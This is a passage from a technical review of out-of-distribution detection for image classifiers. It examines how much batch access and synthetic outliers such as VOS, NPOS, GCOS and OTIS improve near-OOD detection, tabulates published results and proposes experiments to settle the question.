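| OOD images in a batch of 512 | about 267 | about 59 |
| POT's lead, vision transformer | +4.1 | +0.2 |
| POT's lead, ResNet-50 | +10.3 | −5.2 |

As the batch explanation predicts, POT leads where out-of-distribution inputs make up half of each batch, and its lead vanishes or reverses where they make up an eighth. In the full results in Ke and colleagues' preprint, nearly every method with ResNet-50 does better on NINCO than on SSB-hard, often by 5 to 10 points, but POT does 5 points worse. RankFeat is the only other method that does worse on NINCO, where it is worse than guessing.

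Two datasets can't prove this, however, because NINCO is also cleaner than SSB-hard and covers far fewer categories, and such differences could also affect POT's results. Scoring a random sample of 5,879 images from SSB-hard would remove the difference in size and leave the others in place.

### Dual divergence estimation

Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, introduced DDE, the only one of the 21 baselines known to use the test inputs as a population. To avoid estimating either density, they train a small neural network f to make

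(average of f over the test set) − log(average of exp(f) over the ID set)

as large as possible. The maximum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the test set and the ID data, and f(x) becomes the OOD score.

In theory this is an excellent score. The best possible f is the logarithm of the ratio between the test density and the ID density, plus a constant. If a share α of the test set is OOD, this is

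f(x) = log(1 − α + α · p_ood(x) / p_id(x)) + constant,

which rises with the ideal ratio whatever the value of α. An unlabelled test set can therefore teach a detector the best possible ranking, given enough data. The signal gets weaker as α falls. Where OOD inputs are ten times as dense as ID inputs, f rises above its constant by 1.70 if half the test set is OOD, but by only 0.09 if 1% is.

Garg and colleagues tested DDE with ImageNet-1k as the ID data and 51 OOD datasets, including street scenes, textures, X-rays and QR codes. Their comparison of several versions is a rare measurement of how much access to the test set helps. The last row shows ReAct, their best single-input baseline, which truncates unusually large activations.

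| Version | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Fitted to each OOD test set | 4% |
| Fitted in batches | 5% |
| Fitted to each OOD test set plus 3,000 ID test images | 10% |
| Fitted to artificial outliers, never to the test set | 12% |
| ReAct | 18% |

In the default version, the test set seems to contain only OOD images, so f learns to separate them from ID images almost as if it had labels. Adding ID images to the test set makes the test more realistic and raises FPR95 from 4% to 10%. That is only 2 points better than the version that never uses the test set and creates its artificial outliers just by distorting ID images. Using the test set therefore helped much less once it included ID images, at least on these mostly far-OOD data.

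The results on near-OOD images are mixed. In Ke and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, DDE had an average near-OOD AUROC of 80.8%, slightly below the 81.3% of GEN, which scores each input alone. But DDE had the best AUROC of any baseline on the two near-OOD sets where POT gained most over single-input methods, with 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and 76.3% on SSB-hard with the vision transformer. On Tiny ImageNet and NINCO, where POT gained little, DDE trailed the best single-input method by 3 and 6 points.

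This suggests that access to the batch helps, especially on CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard. Access alone is not enough, since POT beats DDE by 6 points on CIFAR-10, and DDE is barely better than guessing on SSB-hard with ResNet-50. One possible reason is that a neural network has many parameters to fit, while POT's virtual outliers depend on the batch only through its mean, which is easier to estimate from a few hundred inputs. Transport may also help, but this comparison doesn't isolate its contribution.

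### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

If the value of a batch lies in its unlabelled OOD inputs, a detector could learn from such inputs in advance and then score each new input alone. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, do this with a method called SAL (separate and learn). It uses "wild" data, which a deployed system can collect as it runs, and of which an unknown share π is OOD:

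1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and compute the average gradient of its loss on those data. The gradient shows how the network's weights would have to change to fit an input better.
2. For each wild input, compute the gradient using the label that the classifier predicts, and subtract the average ID gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, the top singular vector.
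4. Score each wild input by the square of its difference along that direction, and keep the inputs above a threshold that 95% of ID inputs stay below.
5. Train a classifier to separate the labelled ID data from these candidate outliers.

SAL's third and fourth steps resemble the limiting case of POT, which also finds a direction from the unlabelled inputs. But SAL uses squares where POT's limit uses a mean, so outsiders on opposite sides don't cancel out. In the example with outsiders at −3 and 7, the squared distances from the centre are 25 for the outsiders and 4 for the ID inputs.

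Du and colleagues prove that the resulting detector comes close to the best one its family of classifiers allows if there is enough data, the original classifier can fit the ID data almost perfectly, and the wild data differ sufficiently from the ID data. They checked the last condition on textures, a far-OOD set, but this condition is the most likely to fail for near-OOD inputs. The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because those concern detectors trained only on ID data.

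SAL tolerates rare and mislabelled outliers well. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and textures as the OOD part of the wild data, its FPR95 stayed between 5.6% and 5.9% as π varied from 5% to 100%. At π = 5%, the filter missed 37% of the OOD images and flagged 3.1% of the ID images, so nearly half of the candidate outliers were ID images. The final classifier still worked, probably because it trained on thousands of wild images rather than a batch of 512.

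The kind of outlier in the wild data matters much more. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, SAL had an average FPR95 of 0.7% on five far-OOD datasets when the wild data included images from the same dataset as the test, and 7.5% when the wild outliers were random images from elsewhere. Nearest-neighbour distance on a contrastively trained network, which used no outliers, had 10.3%. Most of the benefit therefore came from access to outliers from the same dataset as those in the test, which a test batch also provides.

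Near-OOD inputs remain difficult even when a method has learned from unlabelled examples of them. Du and colleagues used half of the CIFAR-100 classes as ID and the other half as OOD. SAL accepted 29.7% of the OOD images, although images from the OOD classes made up a tenth of the wild data. WOODS, an earlier method that also learns from wild data, accepted 41.3%. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, SAL accepted 24.5% and WOODS 38.9%. These tasks differ from POT's, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they show that unlabelled examples can help considerably with near-OOD inputs without transport.

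Other researchers have considered cases where the wild data and the test data differ. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) allows the share of OOD inputs to be unknown and to differ between the two sets. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Exploiting Mixed Unlabeled Data for Detecting Samples of Seen and Unseen Out-of-Distribution*, add altered copies of the images to the training data to prepare the detector for OOD classes that the unlabelled data lack. A detector of this type gives an input the same score whatever the other test inputs are, so a fixed threshold always classifies that input the same way. Unlike POT, such a detector requires retraining.

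### Inputs that arrive in groups

Defenders of batch methods can reply that inputs often arrive together, and that ignoring the other inputs would then be wasteful. Besides continual learning, Feng and colleagues mention domain adaptation, in which a model has to adjust to a whole new set of data. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives further examples, including quality control in factories and security systems that continuously check a user's identity. Ke and colleagues thought it too strong to assume access to the entire test set, so they chose batches as a compromise.

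The reply justifies the practice, but it doesn't make the comparison with single-input methods fair. It also covers fewer cases than it seems to. POT needs a group with enough out-of-distribution inputs to move the mean, and the group's in-distribution inputs must have roughly the same class proportions as the training data. POT would suit a faulty machine that produces a run of similar defects, but not a camera that films mostly one kind of animal.

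For some groups of test inputs, it is useful to know whether the group as a whole has changed, and the Wasserstein distance can help detect this. Caron and colleagues analyse a test that raises an alarm when √m · W exceeds a critical value, where W is the Wasserstein distance between the ID distribution and the distribution of the m test inputs. They prove that the chance of detecting a change approaches 100% if √m · W grows without limit. If √m · W shrinks to zero, the test detects a change no more often than it raises false alarms, and no other test can do well either.

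Near-OOD groups therefore need many more inputs, since detection requires four times as many when the distance W is half as large. Groups that mix OOD and in-distribution inputs are even harder to detect. If only a tenth of the inputs are OOD, the simplest version of the Wasserstein distance is a tenth as large as for a purely OOD group, so detection requires about a hundred times as many inputs. A successful test applies to the group as a whole and doesn't identify which inputs are OOD.

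Caron and colleagues also ran a small test of transport without a batch. They trained a classifier on handwritten digits, used pictures of clothes as the OOD data, and scored each image by the Wasserstein distance between its softmax output and a uniform distribution. AUROC was 85.3%, compared with 84.8% for the entropy of the softmax and 79.9% for softmax confidence. As with the earlier single-input scores, transport did little better than a simpler formula.

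### Experiments that would decide

The evidence points to batch access as an important part of POT's near-OOD gain, and perhaps the largest. None of it isolates the contribution of transport, but a few inexpensive experiments on the existing networks could:

1. Rank inputs by z·(M − η̄) alone, or by distance to the nearest prototype minus distance to the nearest virtual outlier. Both scores use the batch mean but no transport plan. If they match POT on CIFAR-10 and SSB-hard, transport adds little.
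2. Keep the transport plan but replace the batch mean with the mean of the tuning images. If the gain survives, POT doesn't need to estimate the position of the outsiders from the test batch.
3. Vary the share of OOD images in each batch from 50% down to 1%, using the same near-OOD set throughout. The batch explanation predicts a steep decline, while single-input scores should stay the same.
4. Fill batches with images from only a few of the known classes, and compare the strict constraint with an unbalanced one.
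5. Choose a threshold on batches with one mix of inputs, and measure the error rates on batches with another, including batches that contain no outsiders.

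## Whether synthetic outliers reach the region where near-OOD inputs lie

A test batch can contain real examples of the inputs that a detector has to identify, but designers of synthetic outliers have no such examples and must guess where unfamiliar inputs will fall. Most place the outliers near the border of the training data, on the theory that a network trained on outliers all along the border will learn to reject whatever lies beyond it. Far-OOD inputs are an easy test of this theory because even a rough border excludes them. Near-OOD inputs lie just past the border or even inside it, so they test whether the outliers are in the right place.

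### A thin shell in many dimensions

The following calculation is not from any of the papers. If the feature vectors of one class are rescaled to have standard deviation 1 in every direction, and they follow a normal distribution in 512 dimensions, a typical vector lies √512 ≈ 22.6 from the class average. The VOS outliers form a thin shell only 12% further out, at about 25.4. Their directions are random, so the cosine between an outlier's direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√512 ≈ 0.04, which means the two are almost at right angles.

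Suppose that an unseen class has the same shape as the known class but is shifted by 4 standard deviations in one direction. A detector that scored inputs by their position along that direction would have an AUROC of 99.8%. But fewer than one in 5,000 VOS outliers lie as far in that direction as the centre of the unseen class. The outliers are also slightly further from members of the unseen class than the training vectors are, with an average distance of 34.2 compared with 32.2.

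These outliers are equally likely to point in any direction, so they differ from the training vectors only in their distance from the average. The best possible detector trained on them therefore ranks inputs by that distance, which is the Mahalanobis distance. The table shows how well this ranking detects the shifted class.

| Dimensions | Typical distance from the average | Distance of a VOS outlier | Typical cosine with a fixed direction | AUROC of distance |
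|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 0.04 | 64% |
| 128 | 11.3 | 14.1 | 0.09 | 75% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 0.22 | 91% |

With a shift of 15 instead of 4, distance separates the classes almost perfectly even in 512 dimensions. Outliers on all sides should therefore help a lot with far-OOD inputs but little with near-OOD ones.

This model is a simplification, because real feature vectors are not normally distributed and a trained network will not find the best possible detector. An unseen class may also be shifted by far more than 4 standard deviations if it differs in directions where the known images hardly vary. GCOS relies on this possibility. BOOD and OTIS place their outliers between known images or classes rather than in random directions. Experiments are needed to show whether any of this helps.

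### VOS and NPOS on OpenOOD

OpenOOD includes near-OOD results for VOS and NPOS. Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li helped develop both methods and also co-authored the benchmark, so it is unlikely to be biased against either method. The table gives near-OOD AUROC in per cent from Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1k.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
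| Energy, no outliers | 87.58 | 80.91 | 82.50 |
| VOS | 87.70 | 80.93 | 82.51 |
| NPOS | 89.78 | 78.35 | 79.40 |
| Outlier exposure (real images) | 94.82 | 88.30 | 84.84 |

VOS trains the network to separate outliers by energy, so the natural comparison is the energy score on an ordinary network. On near-OOD inputs, the two differ by at most 0.12 points, less than the variation between training runs. The virtual outliers therefore make no measurable contribution to near-OOD detection in these tests. On the far-OOD sets for CIFAR-100, VOS gains about 1.5 points.

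The difference between near-OOD and far-OOD results is clearer for NPOS. On ImageNet-200, it had the highest far-OOD AUROC (94.5%) of the methods that train without real outliers, but its near-OOD AUROC was 4 points lower than that of softmax confidence on an ordinary network.

Some methods that use no outliers did better. On CIFAR-10, a network that also learned to predict how far an image had been rotated reached a near-OOD AUROC of 92.7%. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to train VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1k. On that dataset, AugMix, a data-augmentation method that trains the classifier on altered copies of its ordinary images, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 78.2% to 82.2%.

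Outlier exposure improved near-OOD detection on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers, but leave open whether less similar ones can help. Moving real outliers towards the training data does not seem to be enough. MixOE, which blends real outlier images with training images, reached only 88.7% on CIFAR-10 and 81.0% on CIFAR-100. MixOE also uses a different loss, so the blending may not be the only reason for these results.

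### Dog breeds and eye diseases

The best evidence in favour of synthetic outliers comes from Karzanov and Detyniecki, who consider near-OOD detection the more critical problem and designed four tests of GCOS around it.

| Test | ID images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits, each with its own colour | The same digits in other colours |
| MVTec | Flawless products of seven kinds | The same products with defects |
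| Stanford Dogs | Ten breeds | Five similar breeds |
| Retinopathy | Five grades of diabetic eye disease, including none | Other diseases, such as glaucoma |

Of the four tests, only the dogs and the eye diseases involve unseen classes. A digit in a new colour is still the same digit, so it would count as ID under OpenOOD's definition. The two tests without unseen classes account for about 70% of GCOS's lead over VOS in the four-test average. The next table gives results in per cent for the tests with unseen classes.

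| Method | Dogs, AUROC | Dogs, FPR95 | Eyes, AUROC | Eyes, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 88.35 | 80.0 | 69.74 | 81.5 |
| VOS | 99.25 | 5.0 | 70.52 | 80.0 |
| Dream-OOD | 79.00 | 80.0 | 73.35 | 89.0 |
| NCIS | 99.35 | 10.0 | 75.29 | 85.5 |
| GCOS, main result | 99.55 | 0.0 | 79.23 | 73.0 |
| GCOS, mean of five runs | 97.39 | 24.0 | 76.60 | 80.0 |

On dogs, VOS improves AUROC by 11 points over training without outliers, and GCOS has no clear advantage over VOS. However, the test set appears to be tiny. A detector that gives every image the same score has an area under the precision–recall curve equal to the share of ID images. Karzanov and Detyniecki report 83.33% for a detector at chance level, which is consistent with 100 ID images and 20 OOD images, although their dataset has 856. If the test set is that small, FPR95 values of 5% and 0% differ by one dog image.

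The results on eye diseases are more informative. When Karzanov and Detyniecki combined GCOS's outliers with the loss from VOS, AUROC was 80.1%, against 70.5% for VOS itself. Only the outliers differ, so this is the clearest evidence that better placement can help with unseen classes. The main GCOS result is less reliable, because its AUROC is almost five standard deviations above the mean of the five repeated runs. In those runs, the detector accepted 80% of the unfamiliar diseases on average, the same as VOS and hardly better than a network trained without outliers.

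The paper also compares GCOS with post-hoc scores, but those comparisons are hard to interpret. On dogs, the largest logit has an AUROC of 58%, while the energy score on the network trained without outliers has 88%. These two scores are closely related and differ by less than a point on every near-OOD benchmark in OpenOOD. The two results must therefore come from different networks or different test images.

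An appendix contains a less favourable result for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are near-OOD for each other in OpenOOD, though Karzanov and Detyniecki discuss them together with far-OOD tests. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Outliers | Loss | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | VOS | 87.08 | 76.47 |
| GCOS | VOS | 83.63 | 76.13 |
| GCOS | GCOS | 82.48 | 72.53 |

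Replacing the VOS outliers with those of GCOS lowers AUROC in both directions, and GCOS's own loss lowers it further. These results may differ from the eye test because retinal photographs all have the same layout, so an unfamiliar lesion is visible in features that hardly vary among known images. Photographs of a new animal probably vary in much the same ways as photographs of known animals.

### Lower confidence without better detection

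The results for OTIS are more complicated, because its effects on confidence differ from its effects on detection. The table shows results from Tang and colleagues in per cent, with images of house numbers as a far-OOD comparison.

| ID data | OOD images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, OTIS | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, OTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 85.98 | 64.79 | 88.35 | 87.19 |
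| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 84.22 | 13.18 | 91.29 | 99.79 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.34 | 61.88 | 78.61 | 74.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 48.27 | 9.30 | 84.15 | 98.04 |

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, OTIS lowers the average confidence on CIFAR-100 images by 21 points, yet AUROC falls slightly and FPR95 barely changes, from 65.0% to 63.4%. AUROC can fall because it depends only on the order of the scores. Much of the drop in confidence probably occurred on images that already ranked below most ID images, where it makes little difference to AUROC, while some ID images lost confidence too.

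OTIS makes a CIFAR-100 classifier more confident on CIFAR-10 images, although it is meant to lower confidence on such inputs. If the classifier has partly learned to recognise OTIS images by the decoder's blur, that cue would not lower its confidence on a sharp photograph of an unknown object.

Lower confidence also doesn't reliably indicate better detection when comparing versions of OTIS. With a seven-layer encoder and decoder instead of five, confidence on CIFAR-100 images fell further, to 59.8%. But FPR95 rose to 68.6%, worse than with ordinary training, and the classifier's error rate rose from 7.5% to 8.6%.

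None of the eight methods that Tang and colleagues tested raised AUROC above that of ordinary training when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and CIFAR-100 the OOD data. Only one did in the reverse direction, and it trains with real outlier images. Outlier exposure lowered AUROC in both directions, despite its strong results in OpenOOD. Tang and colleagues used a different outlier collection and did not test on Tiny ImageNet, which the OpenOOD training outliers resemble. The near-OOD benefit of outlier exposure may therefore also be narrower than the OpenOOD averages suggest.

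### Where the largest gains were measured

The largest reported improvements come from methods that turn outliers into images, but they were measured mostly on far-OOD data. Sun and Liu, and Liao and colleagues, tested SBOG, BOOD and competing methods on images of species, scenes, textures and house numbers, but on none of OpenOOD's near-OOD sets.

LSUN-R, one of the scene collections for CIFAR-100, is unusually easy. Zhang and colleagues excluded it from OpenOOD because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. BOOD accepts 2% of the LSUN-R images but 41% of those from Places365, which are also scenes. Without LSUN-R, the average FPR95 rises from 10.7% to 12.8% for BOOD and from 12.4% to 14.7% for SBOG. These are still very good results, but for images that look nothing like the CIFAR-100 classes.

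Far-OOD rankings do not predict near-OOD rankings well, as the ImageNet-200 results for NPOS show. SBOG could still do well on near-OOD images because its semantic filter keeps each outlier close to the name of a known class, where related classes may also lie. Dream-OOD and NCIS work in a similar way, and their results on dogs and eye diseases are mixed. Dream-OOD did slightly better than using no outliers on eye diseases and worse on dogs, though with 20 images the difference on dogs could be due to chance. Testing the existing SBOG and BOOD networks on near-OOD images would be easy because it requires no new training.

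### Tightening the border on all sides

Supporters of synthetic outliers can reply that an outlier can help without resembling the unseen class. A classifier trained without outliers assigns confident labels far beyond the data. Karzanov and Detyniecki argue that outliers on the outer side of a cluster pull in the border of the confident region, so that a point well past the cluster no longer gets a confident label, even if it looks like none of the training outliers.

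There is good evidence that a network can generalise from one kind of outlier to another. The OTIS images are mixtures of known objects and look nothing like house numbers, but they raised the AUROC on house numbers from 91% to almost 100%.

Whether synthetic outliers help a network reject near-OOD inputs depends on how far they move the border in toward the training data. If a network learns from outliers on all sides of a class to reject inputs far from the class average, it will reject images of house numbers but still accept a wolf that lies as close to the dog average as many dogs do. This matches the results for VOS, NPOS and OTIS, which detect far-OOD inputs much better than near-OOD ones.

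Using more outliers does not solve the problem if their directions are random. In 512 dimensions, even the best-aligned of a million random outliers would point about 78° away from a given unseen class. Consistent with this, Karzanov and Detyniecki found no clear benefit from generating more GCOS outliers per class and suspect that quality and diversity matter more than number. A well-chosen direction can help, as it did in the eye-disease test, but the same rule for choosing directions gave worse results on CIFAR.

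### When outliers come too close

Outliers moved closer to the data may overlap with real training images. The network is then trained to treat the same region as both familiar and unfamiliar, and it becomes less confident about familiar inputs. Earlier examples of this are the noisy training features in the VOS experiments and the BOOD images that still showed known classes. BOOD's extra steps and GCOS's two percentiles are meant to keep outliers at a middle distance from the data.

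Sun and Liu measured the trade-off on time series by varying the minimum energy at which SBOG accepts an outlier. The average F1 score was 0.387 with the threshold at the 50th percentile of the training energies, 0.432 at the 95th and 0.384 at the 99th. The best threshold may differ for near-OOD images, since the right distance depends on how far away the unfamiliar inputs are. If their features overlap with those of known classes, no distance avoids the trade-off.

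FPR95 partly hides a detector's tendency to mistake ID images for outliers. The threshold is always set to accept 95% of the ID test images, so if the detector starts giving ID images more outlier-like scores, the metric shows more OOD images accepted rather than more ID images rejected. The effect is easier to see with familiar objects that look slightly different from the training images.

One such case is the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, including blurred and noisy ones, that Tang and colleagues count as OOD. The table gives the percentage of each kind of image that a CIFAR-10 classifier rejects when its threshold accepts 95% of clean ID images.

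| Images | Ordinary training | OTIS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (unseen classes) | 35.0 | 36.6 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 16.7 | 33.8 |

OTIS detects hardly any more images of unseen classes, but it rejects twice as many corrupted images of known classes. Rejecting a badly corrupted image can be sensible if the classifier would have mislabelled it. For near-OOD detection, however, this is a poor trade-off, because the detector now treats a blurred image of a dog almost the same as an image of an unknown animal.

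Other detectors also have this problem. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as ID, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors on ImageNet-1k fell by more than 10 points. They did not test VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1k, so it is unclear whether the synthetic outliers those methods use make the drop larger.

### Measuring whether outliers are in the right place

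None of the papers measures how close its outliers come to real near-OOD inputs. Tang and colleagues report the distance between OTIS images and the ID data. This shows that the outliers are close to the ID data, but not whether they are on the side where unseen classes lie. Sun and Liu note that there is no generally accepted measure of how faithful a synthetic outlier is, and judge outliers by the detector's results instead. They also prove that, under certain conditions, SBOG's output approaches what it would be if the full ID distribution were known. They point out that this proof applies to SBOG's own energy criterion and not to an independently defined border.

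Researchers could use existing data to measure directly whether synthetic outliers reach the near-OOD region. They could compute feature vectors for the synthetic outliers and for real near-OOD images with one network trained without outliers, so that every method shares the same feature space. For each unseen class, they could find the nearest known class and measure the angle between two directions from its average, one to the unseen class and one to the best-aligned outlier. They should also compare distances, since an outlier can lie in the right direction but be too close or too far away. The number of outliers should be the same for every method, because a larger set tends to contain a closer match by chance.

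The next step is to compare these measurements with the gain in AUROC on each unseen class, relative to the same network trained without outliers. CIFAR-100 provides a hundred such classes for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and SSB-hard provides 980 for ImageNet-1k. If outliers work by reaching the region where near-OOD inputs lie, the gains should be largest for classes with an outlier nearby. If tightening the border around the training data on all sides is enough, the gains should depend on a class's distance from the training data and not on where the outliers are.

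Training on real outliers can show how much better placement of synthetic outliers could improve detection. A test could train one network on images from half of the unseen classes and evaluate it on the other half, with related classes split between the halves. If this network does much better than one trained on synthetic outliers, the synthetic outliers are in the wrong place. If it does no better, the features or the training method are the more likely obstacle. The test should also count how many corrupted images of known classes each network rejects, since a network can detect more images of unseen classes by rejecting more images of known ones.
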